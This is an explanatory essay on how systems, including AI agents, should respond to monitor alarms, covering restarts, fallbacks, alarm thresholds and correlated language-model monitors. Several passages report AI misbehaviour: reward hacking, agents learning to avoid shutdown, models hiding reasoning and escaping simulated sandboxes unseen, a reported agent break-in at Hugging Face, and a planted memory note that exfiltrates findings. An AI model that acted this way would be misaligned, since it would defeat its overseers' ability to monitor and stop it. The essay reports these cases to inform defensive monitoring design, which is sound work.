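*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses alarms in training without penalizing the model. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, the training program stores what the model learns from it in a separate set of weights, which the researchers delete afterwards. In their experiments, this could also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

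### Learning to avoid a halt

A halt can act as a penalty if a component keeps learning while it works. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyses this problem using the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and carries it indoors. The robot loses its reward, so it may learn to stay inside or even to disable the off-switch. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

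Some learning methods meet this standard and others don't. Suppose a robot earns 6 for sorting boxes indoors, 10 for fetching a box from outside, and 0 for going out and returning empty-handed, which interruptions force it to do half the time. Sarsa estimates the value of going outside from the action the robot actually takes next, so its estimate averages 5 and the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, which is still 10, so the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent still gets enough chances to explore, and they modify Sarsa so that it is too.

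The proof in "Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's actions. If a halt instead ends the task and the training program records a reward of zero, a Q-learning agent will learn to expect less reward from the actions that led to the halt. The proof also covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. A capable planner could still avoid a halt because it works out that it can't finish its task while halted.

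A safely interruptible component also learns nothing useful from being halted. If the research assistant's planner opens a colleague's private files and the monitor halts it, the planner will be just as likely to open them the next day. The monitor has to catch the behaviour every time until the developers correct it.

### Models that reveal less

In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

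*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises tests of whether AI models can evade monitoring. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving particular content out of it when researchers tell them to. The tests don't show how often models do this without instructions. Newer models were also better at escaping a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. Some models behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored, which makes planted test cases less reliable.

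The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Monitors that interpret a planner's reasoning are the most vulnerable to this trend. A fixed limit on the tool caller, such as a ban on deleting files outside one folder, doesn't depend on interpreting the reasoning, but it works only if the planner can't find a flaw in the software that enforces it.

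## What happens after an alarm, and when stopping does harm

An alarm doesn't have to lead to a full stop. The table lists seven responses, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | What the design must provide | What the response can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the component | Control over when each action runs | Harm from a single action |
| Deny it tools | A permission check outside the component | Wrong answers |
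| Retry the step | Steps that can run twice without harm | Faults that recur every time |
| Restart the component | Isolation, and state stored elsewhere | Faults in the stored state |
| Roll back | Saved states and a log of outside effects | Effects nobody can undo, such as a sent e-mail |
| Switch to a fallback | A replacement with access to the current state | Faults that both components share |
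| Stop the whole system | A safe state, and some working part that can reach it | Harm to people who depend on the system |

Most of these responses require components to be isolated, so that each can affect the others only through defined channels and stopping one leaves the rest intact. A restart also requires the component to keep any data worth saving in a separate store, where a new copy can read it.

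### Slowing a program down

By 2000, commercial programs for detecting break-ins could cut connections and kill processes, but the risk of cutting off a legitimate user was too high for these responses to be widely used. Somayaji and Forrest (2000) proposed a milder response in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*. Their system, pH, slows down a program that behaves unusually.

A program uses system calls to ask the operating system for things such as opening a file or starting another program. For each program, pH learns which calls normally come before which others within a window of six calls. It treats a call as anomalous if the window contains a pair it has not recorded, and it counts the anomalies among the last 128 calls. If that count is *n* and *n* is at least 1, every call has to wait for

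4 × 2ⁿ hundredths of a second

at the setting used in the experiments. The delay therefore grows exponentially rather than in proportion to the number of anomalies. One recent anomaly delays each call by 0.08 seconds, four by 0.64 seconds, ten by 41 seconds and sixteen by about 44 minutes. A single odd call costs about ten seconds in total, spread over the 128 calls it takes to drop out of the count.

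Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks that would each give an intruder full control of the computer. They also tested a harsher response, in which pH blocks an anomalous program from starting another.

| Attack | Delays alone | Refusing to start programs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a remote-login program | The attacker got in, over a slow connection | Stopped it |
| Memory error in the same program | The attacker got in, but every call was slow | Stopped it |
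| Flaw in the operating system, reached through a mail program | Stopped it, with delays of at least two hours | No effect |

Delays alone stopped only the attack that caused many anomalies, because the other two needed just a few unusual calls. The combination stopped all three, but three attacks are a small test.

False alarms could still do harm, because delaying a component that everything else relies on is almost the same as halting it. When pH delayed the program that controls the screen, it sometimes froze the user's whole session or left the video hardware in an inconsistent state.

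Delaying an AI agent would help mainly if something used the extra time to check its actions. Otherwise, a tool caller about to send a single harmful e-mail will send it a minute later. Somayaji and Forrest suggest running more demanding analysis while a suspicious program waits. In the research assistant, a language model could read the e-mail during that minute, though the computing cost would be hard to justify for every message.

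### Restarting one component at a time

A restart often clears a fault even when nobody knows the cause, because it returns software to the starting state that its developers understand and test best. But restarting a large program interrupts everyone using it. In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested whether a system could restart only the faulty part.

They rebuilt an auction website from small components, such as one for placing bids and another for searching. They kept important data outside the components, with accounts and bids in a database and each user's login and selected items in a separate session store. If a component called one that was restarting, it received a message to try again later.

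The researchers simulated 500 users and inserted three faults, ten minutes apart. A recovery program then restarted either the faulty component and any others tied to it, or the whole server process.

| | Component restart | Process restart |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 0.4–0.8 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Average failed requests per recovery | 78 | 3,917 |

Restarting components was faster than restarting the whole process, and the rest of the site kept working in the meantime. Component restarts also left the session store intact, whereas the process restart erased it, so some users' requests kept failing after the server had recovered. Keeping the session store on another machine would have prevented those later failures, so part of the advantage of component restarts comes from where the researchers stored the data.

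In another experiment, the system sent a faulty server's requests to healthy servers while one of the faulty server's components restarted. On average, 162 requests failed, about twice as many as when the faulty server kept receiving requests. The healthy servers had no record of the users' sessions, and most of the faulty server's components could still have handled those users' requests. Switching to a fallback during a quick restart can therefore lose more work than leaving the faulty server in use.

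Candea and colleagues also tried 26 kinds of fault. They count 19 as curable without restarting the whole process, although two of these disappeared without any restart. In four of the 19, the site worked again but the database could still contain errors that somebody had to repair by hand. All four involved values that looked valid but were wrong, such as identity numbers swapped between two users.

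### Restarting on a doubtful alarm

If restarting a component loses little work, a monitor can be useful even when it often restarts healthy components. Each component restart loses about 78 requests, so fifty lose about 3,900, slightly fewer than one process restart. A monitor could therefore make 49 unnecessary component restarts for every useful one and still lose less work than a perfect monitor that restarts the whole process. Candea and colleagues claim on this basis that their method is worthwhile at a false-positive rate of up to 98%.

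The 98% figure is the share of restarts that were mistaken (49 out of 50), not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of healthy checks that trigger an alarm. Suppose a monitor checks a component every second, and the component has one real fault a day. If the monitor also raises 49 false alarms a day, its false-alarm rate is only about 0.06%. At a false-alarm rate of 98%, it would restart the component almost continuously.

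The comparison also assumes that the alternative is restarting the whole process. If both monitors can restart single components, the more accurate one still loses fewer requests. The auction site handled short, independent requests, so each restart interrupted little work, but a planner restarted two hours into a literature review could lose all its work. For long operations, Candea and colleagues suggest saving the component's state at intervals, but they warn that a saved state may contain the fault.

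The site could also hide many restarts from its users. When a component was unavailable, the server told the user's browser to try again in two seconds, which prevented roughly half of the failures. Waiting 0.2 seconds before the restart, so that requests already in progress could finish, prevented most of the rest. For the browsing component, the average number of failed requests fell from 20 to 8 with retries and to 0 with both measures. The retries applied only to idempotent requests, which have the same effect whether they run once or twice, so they covered searching for a paper but not sending an e-mail.

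### Knowing when to stop restarting

A restart can't cure every fault, so the system needs a rule for when to stop trying restarts. The recovery program on the auction site started with the smallest restart that might work. If failures continued, it restarted the web component, then the whole application, the server process and finally the operating system. If that failed too, or if the same pattern of failures kept returning, it notified a person.

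In Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson engineers created for telephone exchanges, a program called a supervisor starts other programs and restarts any that crash. Developers set a maximum number of restarts within a period, by default one in five seconds. If a crash would take the supervisor past that limit, it stops all the programs it manages and then itself. A supervisor one level higher may then restart the whole group, subject to its own limit.

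These limits multiply. Suppose two levels of supervisor each allow three restarts within a long period. The lower supervisor shuts down at a component's fourth crash, and the higher one shuts down when the lower one has done so four times. The component can therefore crash 16 times before the problem reaches the third level. If the tool caller sends an e-mail just before each crash, the recipient will get 16 copies.

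A time-based restart limit can also miss slow, repeated crashes. With the default setting, a component that crashes every ten seconds never exceeds the limit, so the supervisor keeps restarting it. A second limit over a longer period, such as ten restarts a day, would catch this.

A half-open circuit breaker uses trial calls to decide when to let a halted component back. Engineers often double the wait before the next trial after each failure and add a random amount to it. Without the random amount, 1,000 assistants that lost the same search service would all try it again in the same second, 60 seconds later. If each waits a random time between 30 and 90 seconds, about 17 try in any one second.

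The research assistant's trial calls should be harmless. The retriever could run searches with known answers, and the tool caller could move files in a test folder. But a few successes are weak evidence against an intermittent fault. If a component fails on one call in ten, it has a 73% chance of passing three trials.

### Handing control to a simpler program

A backup identical to the original is likely to have the same design errors. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, deliberately uses a different backup. A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better. A simple controller, which engineers can analyse thoroughly and sometimes prove correct, is ready to take over. A small decision program switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state that the simple controller couldn't recover from.

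Consider a car whose simple controller can only brake. At 20 metres per second, with the brakes slowing it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. If the decision program checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. The program must therefore hand over when an obstacle is 42 metres away, or slightly earlier if the car might speed up in the meantime. It doesn't have to determine whether the complex controller is faulty. It only has to calculate whether braking would still work at the next check.

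This makes the monitor's task easier than detecting an anomaly in a neural network, and it protects against faults that nobody foresaw. But it requires a correct model of the machine and its brakes, and sensors that detect the obstacle. It also requires a simple controller that can keep the machine safe, which isn't available for every task.

Nobody has a simple, verified program for reviewing medical literature, but the research assistant could still have a fallback that lists the papers found so far without interpreting them. For the tool caller, the equivalent of the 42-metre line is the last moment at which a simple program could undo everything. Such a program can undo moving a file within the user's own folders if a log records where the file came from. It can't undo a permanent deletion, so the check has to come before the file is deleted.

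### The loss of the first Ariane 5

All of these responses are based on the assumption that a halted component does no harm. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine's ignition sequence began, because two healthy components had shut themselves down. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened.

The rocket had two inertial reference systems, units that measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran as a backup that the main computer could switch to immediately. Their hardware and software were identical and came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4.

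Each unit also ran a routine that aligned its sensors before launch. The routine's results had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, keeping it running had let engineers resume a countdown after a late interruption without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the old and new rockets could share software.

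During the flight, the routine tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number was too large. The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four but not the other three, including this one, to limit the load on the computer. They believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked those beliefs against flight data.

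The failed conversion raised an exception. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor. The backup shut down first, 36.7 seconds into the sequence. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters loose. This triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed.

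The board wrote, "It was the decision to cease the processor operation which finally proved fatal." Restarting a unit would not have helped, because it can't easily recalculate the rocket's orientation in flight. The shutdown rule was reasonable for random hardware faults, which seldom strike both units at once, but with a design error it guaranteed that the backup would fail under the same conditions as the active unit.

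If the software had halted only the alignment routine, the units could have kept measuring. The board recommended confining exceptions to the task that caused them and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best available data. The second recommendation has a risk, because a fault in the orientation calculation itself could have produced plausible but wrong measurements. A unit can mark its data as doubtful, but this helps only if the main computer checks for the mark and has a rule for using such data.

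Engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but they used software models in place of the real inertial units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and the planned trajectory would have exposed the error.

### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

Stopping a car can leave it in an unsafe state, for example if it stops in a fast lane. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. A traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026) put the number at 100 or more. The police attributed the stoppage to a system failure and, AP reported, knew of no injuries.

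*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that videos showed other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis. One passenger's taxi stopped on an elevated ring road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology article, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers, which it says triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that stopped each car where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University whom Wang quotes, also considered a communication failure the most likely cause. Baidu had not confirmed this by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that a limited service had returned to some outlying districts.

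If the account is correct, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping may be acceptable when one car on a quiet street loses its connection, but the loss of a shared connection can stop a hundred cars at once, wherever they are. Zhu said the cars should ideally pull over to the roadside. To do this, a car has to keep its steering, sensors and planning running after the alarm, so the response can't begin by halting them. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard would require cars to use their onboard systems to handle a lost connection.

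The cause is clearer in an earlier case. When a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

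Asking a person is a mild response to one alarm, but it can turn into a halt when a single cause raises many alarms together. Even a small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose a control centre can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive each minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take six minutes to reach the front.

Waymo later paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It also began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Autonomous cars have also obstructed emergency services by stopping, though they have caused problems in other ways too. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator found a pattern of interference with emergency crews and demanded that manufacturers solve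 it.

### Halting parts of the research assistant

Suppose the user asks the assistant to move 40 files into a new folder and then e-mail its location to three colleagues. If the monitor halts the tool caller after 20 files, the files are left in two places, and any program that expects them together may fail. If the monitor instead halts it after the first e-mail, only one of the three colleagues has been told where the files are.

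Databases avoid half-finished changes with transactions, groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. On the auction site, restarting a component cancelled its open transactions, and the database undid their partial changes. Ordinary files and e-mail don't usually have this protection, so the assistant's designers have to provide some of it. The tool caller could copy all 40 files and check the copies before sending the e-mails and deleting the originals. A halt during copying would then leave the original folder complete.

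A log of planned and finished actions lets a separate program clean up after a halt. If the halt interrupted a file move, that program could finish the move or return the files to the old folder. It shouldn't leave the choice to the tool caller, which may be faulty. If an e-mail has already gone out, the program can only send a correction. Each message should also carry a unique number, so that the mail program can block a duplicate if the tool caller halts after sending a message but before recording it.

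Restarting a component does not fix a corrupted memory. Suppose a hostile web page has planted a note in the planner's memory that tells it to send every finding to an outside address. The monitor catches the first attempt and restarts the planner, which reads the same note and tries again. After several restarts, the system may switch to a fallback planner, which will also read the note.

Memory is designed to survive restarts, which makes them less disruptive but is also partly why a malicious note can persist after one. Candea and colleagues acknowledge that a restart clears less when more of the state is outside the component. They want the store to detect and repair bad data, but a malicious note is ordinary text that passes any format check.

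Rolling the memory back to an earlier copy would remove the note if the copy predates it. If the planner stored the note at step 12 and the alarm came at step 40, a rollback would also discard 28 steps of work. The assistant could lose less by recording where each note came from and which other notes the planner used to write it. The system could then delete every note traced to the hostile page and keep the rest. These records would be incomplete, because the planner may not record every note that affected its reasoning.

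Other parts of the system may also depend on the halted one. On the auction site, the five components for users, items, bids, categories and regions were so closely tied that the system always restarted them together. An Erlang supervisor can restart just the crashed component, its whole group, or the crashed component and those that started after it. In the assistant, the system should at least notify the planner that the retriever has restarted, because the planner may be waiting for a search that the new copy has no record of.

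Hidden connections between components are harder to deal with. Candea and colleagues demonstrated this by having one component open a database connection, lock some data and share the connection with a second component. When they restarted the first, the second kept the connection open, so the lock remained until the connection timed out. Restarting the whole process would have released the lock at once. One remedy is to grant components resources for a limited time, so that a lock expires unless the component holding it keeps renewing it.

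A protective halt can cause problems in seemingly unrelated parts of a system. An outage of about 30 minutes affected several OpenAI models, with GPT-4o mini the worst affected of the major ones. OpenAI attributed the outage to an interaction between automated systems that allocate computing capacity, after a protective circuit breaker had paused some scheduling.

### What AI developers built in 2026

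In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later paused AI training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). People made the decision to pause, which was the most severe response in the table.

OpenAI has since automated part of the response. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but for now a person still has to pause the activity.

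Pausing by default is a sensible rule when staff can't tell whether an alarm is real, but an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 more actions before the 30-minute deadline. Slowing the agent or denying it tools while staff investigate would limit the damage and would disrupt less work than a full halt if the alarm proved false. The rule could also pause many healthy agents if one change to their shared software raised alarms in all of them and staff couldn't review every alarm in time.

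OpenAI previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely, Fortune reported. By November, it monitored most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Anthropic has focused more on whether its monitors detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Its system can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. Axios reports a test in which the monitor examined each of 40 simulated attacks ten times. It caught eight of them every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. Improving the response to an alarm would not help with attacks the monitor never catches. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

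MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to reach other systems, and MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. An operator has to trigger the product, so it is not a self-monitoring system by itself, but a developer could connect it to a monitor and start by halting only a single request. Blocking credentials would stop an agent from moving more files, but it would also stop the agent from putting back the 20 it had already moved, so the cleanup program needs its own credentials.

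## Where to set the alarm threshold

Designers can calculate the best alarm threshold from the costs of the two mistakes a monitor can make, false shutdowns and missed faults.

Suppose a false shutdown costs *C*, a missed fault costs *L*, and the component is faulty with probability *p*. Halting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and leaving it running has an expected cost of *pL*. Halting is therefore better when

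*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If wrongly halting the research assistant's tool caller wastes 5 minutes of the user's time and missing a fault wastes 8 hours, the alarm threshold is a fault probability of 5/485, or about 1%. The system should then halt the tool caller even if it is almost 99% likely to be healthy. Elkan (2001) derives the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

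In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if it exceeds about 2%. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems and treats the threshold as an economic quantity that has to change with the stakes. The tool caller should therefore have a lower alarm threshold when it is about to delete a folder than when it is about to rename a file.

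Designers also have to measure the losses from a false alarm and a missed fault against the same baseline. Elkan criticises a cost table for bank loans that assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although either refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash. Similarly, halting the tool caller takes 5 minutes whether or not it is faulty. If a fault would take 10 minutes to clean up, a correct halt saves only 5 minutes, so *L* is 5 and the threshold is 50%. Using the full 10 minutes as *L* would incorrectly give 33%.

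### Ten faults in a million steps

When faults are rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a component takes a million steps and 10 of them are faulty. A monitor that catches 90% of the faulty steps and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are true.

Halting on every alarm loses about 1,000*C* and saves 9*L*, so it is still worthwhile if *L* is more than about 111 times *C*. If a false shutdown lasts 5 minutes, a missed fault would have to lose more than about nine hours. The 8-hour fault in the earlier example falls just short.

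In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked through a similar case, a computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be true if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught only 70%. The false-alarm rate has a much larger effect. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms would be true, even with perfect detection.

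Current detectors for AI agents are far from such low rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold intended to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. The proportion of true alarms also depends on the harmless runs. It would be about 12% if they were all ordinary, but only 4% if they were all hard to distinguish from attacks.

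Tests that contain many failures can hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false when failures are rare. In one test by Naagarajan and Streif, 97% to 99% of the alarms were true, but 87% of the runs had failed. If only 1% of runs failed, and a detector caught all of them but also raised false alarms on 10% of the other runs, only about 9% of its alarms would be true.

### Checking each alarm again

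A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. In the million-step example, it leaves about 8.6 true alarms and 10 false ones, so nearly half are true. Halting on confirmed alarms is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 1.2 times *C*, compared with 111 times for the first monitor alone.

But the second check also dismisses some true alarms, so it misses an average of 0.45 more faults while avoiding 990 false shutdowns. If *L* is more than 2,200 times *C*, the extra missed faults do more harm than the avoided shutdowns would have, and the system should halt on every first alarm. The component also has to pause during the second check so that a fault can't do damage in the meantime.

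Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured rates for a two-stage check. Claude Code is a program in which an AI model writes and runs code, and auto mode checks risky actions before they run. In the first stage, a model gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reconsiders it, this time reasoning in writing.

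| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These rates imply that the second stage confirmed about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the true alarms about overreaching actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous in this way, the second stage would do more good than harm only if a missed danger were less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. The 17% comes from just 52 actions, so the real figure could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

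How much a false alarm disrupts work also depends on what happens after the block. The model gets the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually causes one retry. Ending the session each time would make the tool almost unusable for long tasks, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block.

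### Voting on alarms

The losses from a false halt and a missed fault also determine how many monitors should have to agree before a halt. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of halting rules, that the monitors are independent and each has a 1% false-alarm rate. Here that rate is per step, and each monitor now misses 10% of faults. The last column gives the expected loss over a million steps with 10 faults.

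| Rule for halting | False-alarm rate per step | Faults missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor decides | 1% | 10% | 10,000*C* + *L* |
| Any one of two | 2% | 1% | 19,900*C* + 0.1*L* |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 19% | 100*C* + 1.9*L* |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% | 300*C* + 0.28*L* |

The two-of-three rule is better than a single monitor in both respects. If *L* is less than about 12 times *C*, using none of these rules gives the lowest expected loss. The both-of-two rule is best when *L* is between about 12 and 120 times *C*, the two-of-three rule is best from there up to about 109,000 times *C*, and the one-of-two rule is best above that.

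Chemical plants and oil platforms use similar rules in their automatic shutdown systems. Engineers call a shutdown without a real emergency a spurious trip. The safety standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips for each shutdown function (Ye, 2020, *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*). In Ye's example, two of three pressure sensors must report high pressure before the system closes two valves on a pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow, so the system still works if one sticks open, but the flow also stops if one closes by mistake.

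*Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, generalises this trade-off. A system that acts when *k* of *n* parts respond can tolerate *n* − *k* parts that fail to respond and *k* − 1 that respond by mistake. A two-of-three system can tolerate one of each, while a one-of-two system can't tolerate any part responding by mistake.

For two of three, Ye gives the rate of spurious trips as

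6(1 − *β*)²*λ*²*T* + *βλ*.

Here *λ* is the rate of false activations per sensor, *T* is the repair time, and *β* is the share of false activations that affect all the sensors at once. Suppose each sensor activates falsely once in 10 years, a repair takes three days and *β* is 10%. If either of two sensors could trigger a shutdown, the plant would have a spurious trip about every 5 years. Under the two-of-three rule, it would have one about every 96 years, and common causes would account for about 96% of these trips. Without common causes, the interval would be about 2,000 years.

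Voting also can't prevent a false alarm when the same outside cause affects every detector. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of reflected sunlight that a system mistakes for a fire. Three flame detectors facing the same reflection could all raise an alarm.

Combining detectors can raise the false-alarm rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. The ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high, so if 1% of images were AI-generated, only 13% of its alarms would be true, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

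### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Monitors built from language models are far from independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as judging whether a program was correct. Each model either approved or rejected an item, which for a monitor corresponds to leaving a component running or raising an alarm.

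Li and Hai assume that a hidden score determines each vote, and estimate how strongly the models' scores correlate. For open models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, so a majority vote among three samples barely helped. Asking one model three times whether a planner looks faulty is therefore a poor substitute for using three different monitors.

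Applying a correlation of 0.6 to the monitors in the earlier example gives the following results under Li and Hai's statistical model.

| Rule for halting | False-alarm rate per step | Faults missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor decides | 1% | 10% | 10,000*C* + *L* |
| Any one of two | 1.8% | 3.9% | 18,100*C* + 0.39*L* |
| Both of two | 0.19% | 16% | 1,880*C* + 1.6*L* |
| Two of three | 0.42% | 7.3% | 4,220*C* + 0.73*L* |

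The two-of-three rule now causes 14 times as many false alarms and misses more than twice as many faults as it would with independent monitors. If *L* is 1,000 times *C*, designers who assumed independence would choose this rule and expect to lose about 580*C*, but the real expected loss would be about 4,950*C*. Using only two monitors and requiring both to agree would reduce the expected loss to about 3,490*C*.

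Li and Hai tested whether accounting for correlation between models leads to better thresholds. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the items and measured losses on the other half. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to minimize loss, while assuming the models were independent, reduced this to 52.50, and including the correlations reduced it further to 50.77. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but most of the improvement over majority voting came without them.

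Those results cover cases where the two kinds of mistake cause broadly similar total losses. In the study, the expected loss from approving every bad item ranged from a quarter to four times that from rejecting every good one. With 10 faults in a million steps, this range corresponds to an *L* between 25,000 and 400,000 times *C*. For less harmful faults, the study is weaker evidence about how much designers would gain.

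Adding more monitors doesn't solve the problem, as the low effective number of voters in groups of similar models also suggests. Li and Hai calculate that if each model is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of models would still make 21% to 90% as many errors as a single model, depending on how correlated the models are.

Errors can also be more strongly correlated for one kind of mistake than for another. If models err together more often on bad items than on good ones, approval by all nine models can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by only eight of the nine. Similarly, if no monitor raises an alarm, that could be a sign of a fault that they all miss.

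### The argument for aggressive halting

One argument for halting a component at the slightest sign of trouble is that a missed fault can do thousands of times as much harm as a false shutdown. This argument assumes that designers know how much harm a missed fault would do, that halting prevents that harm, that a false shutdown does the same harm however many halts there are, and that the monitor's fault probabilities are accurate.

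A rough estimate of *L* is sometimes enough. In the example with 1,000 false alarms and 9 true ones, halting on every alarm is worthwhile whether *L* is 500 or 5,000 times *C*. An estimate that ranges from 50 to 500 times *C* is too rough to settle whether to halt on every alarm.

The monitor in that example misses one fault, so a step without an alarm still has about a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty. If *L* is more than a million times *C*, the rule therefore requires a halt even when there is no alarm. The component then shouldn't run at all unless designers can limit the damage it could do, for example by removing its permission to delete files.

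### Halts that come too late

If halting prevents only a share *s* of the loss, the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + *sL*). If *s* is 10%, halting on every alarm in the million-step example is worthwhile only if *L* is more than about 1,110 times *C*. If halting prevents none of the loss, it isn't justified at any fault probability. Some halts also cause harm, as the Ariane 5 shutdowns did.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how much an intervention could help simulated robots that were moving objects. They saved each robot's state every few steps, then restarted from many of those states and tried different responses. With one robot model, 66 runs on a difficult set of tasks failed. Only 14 of these included a moment from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded. The number rose to 34 when they added a scripted manoeuvre in which the robot could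 release the object and draw back. In some other conditions, the manoeuvre made success less likely.

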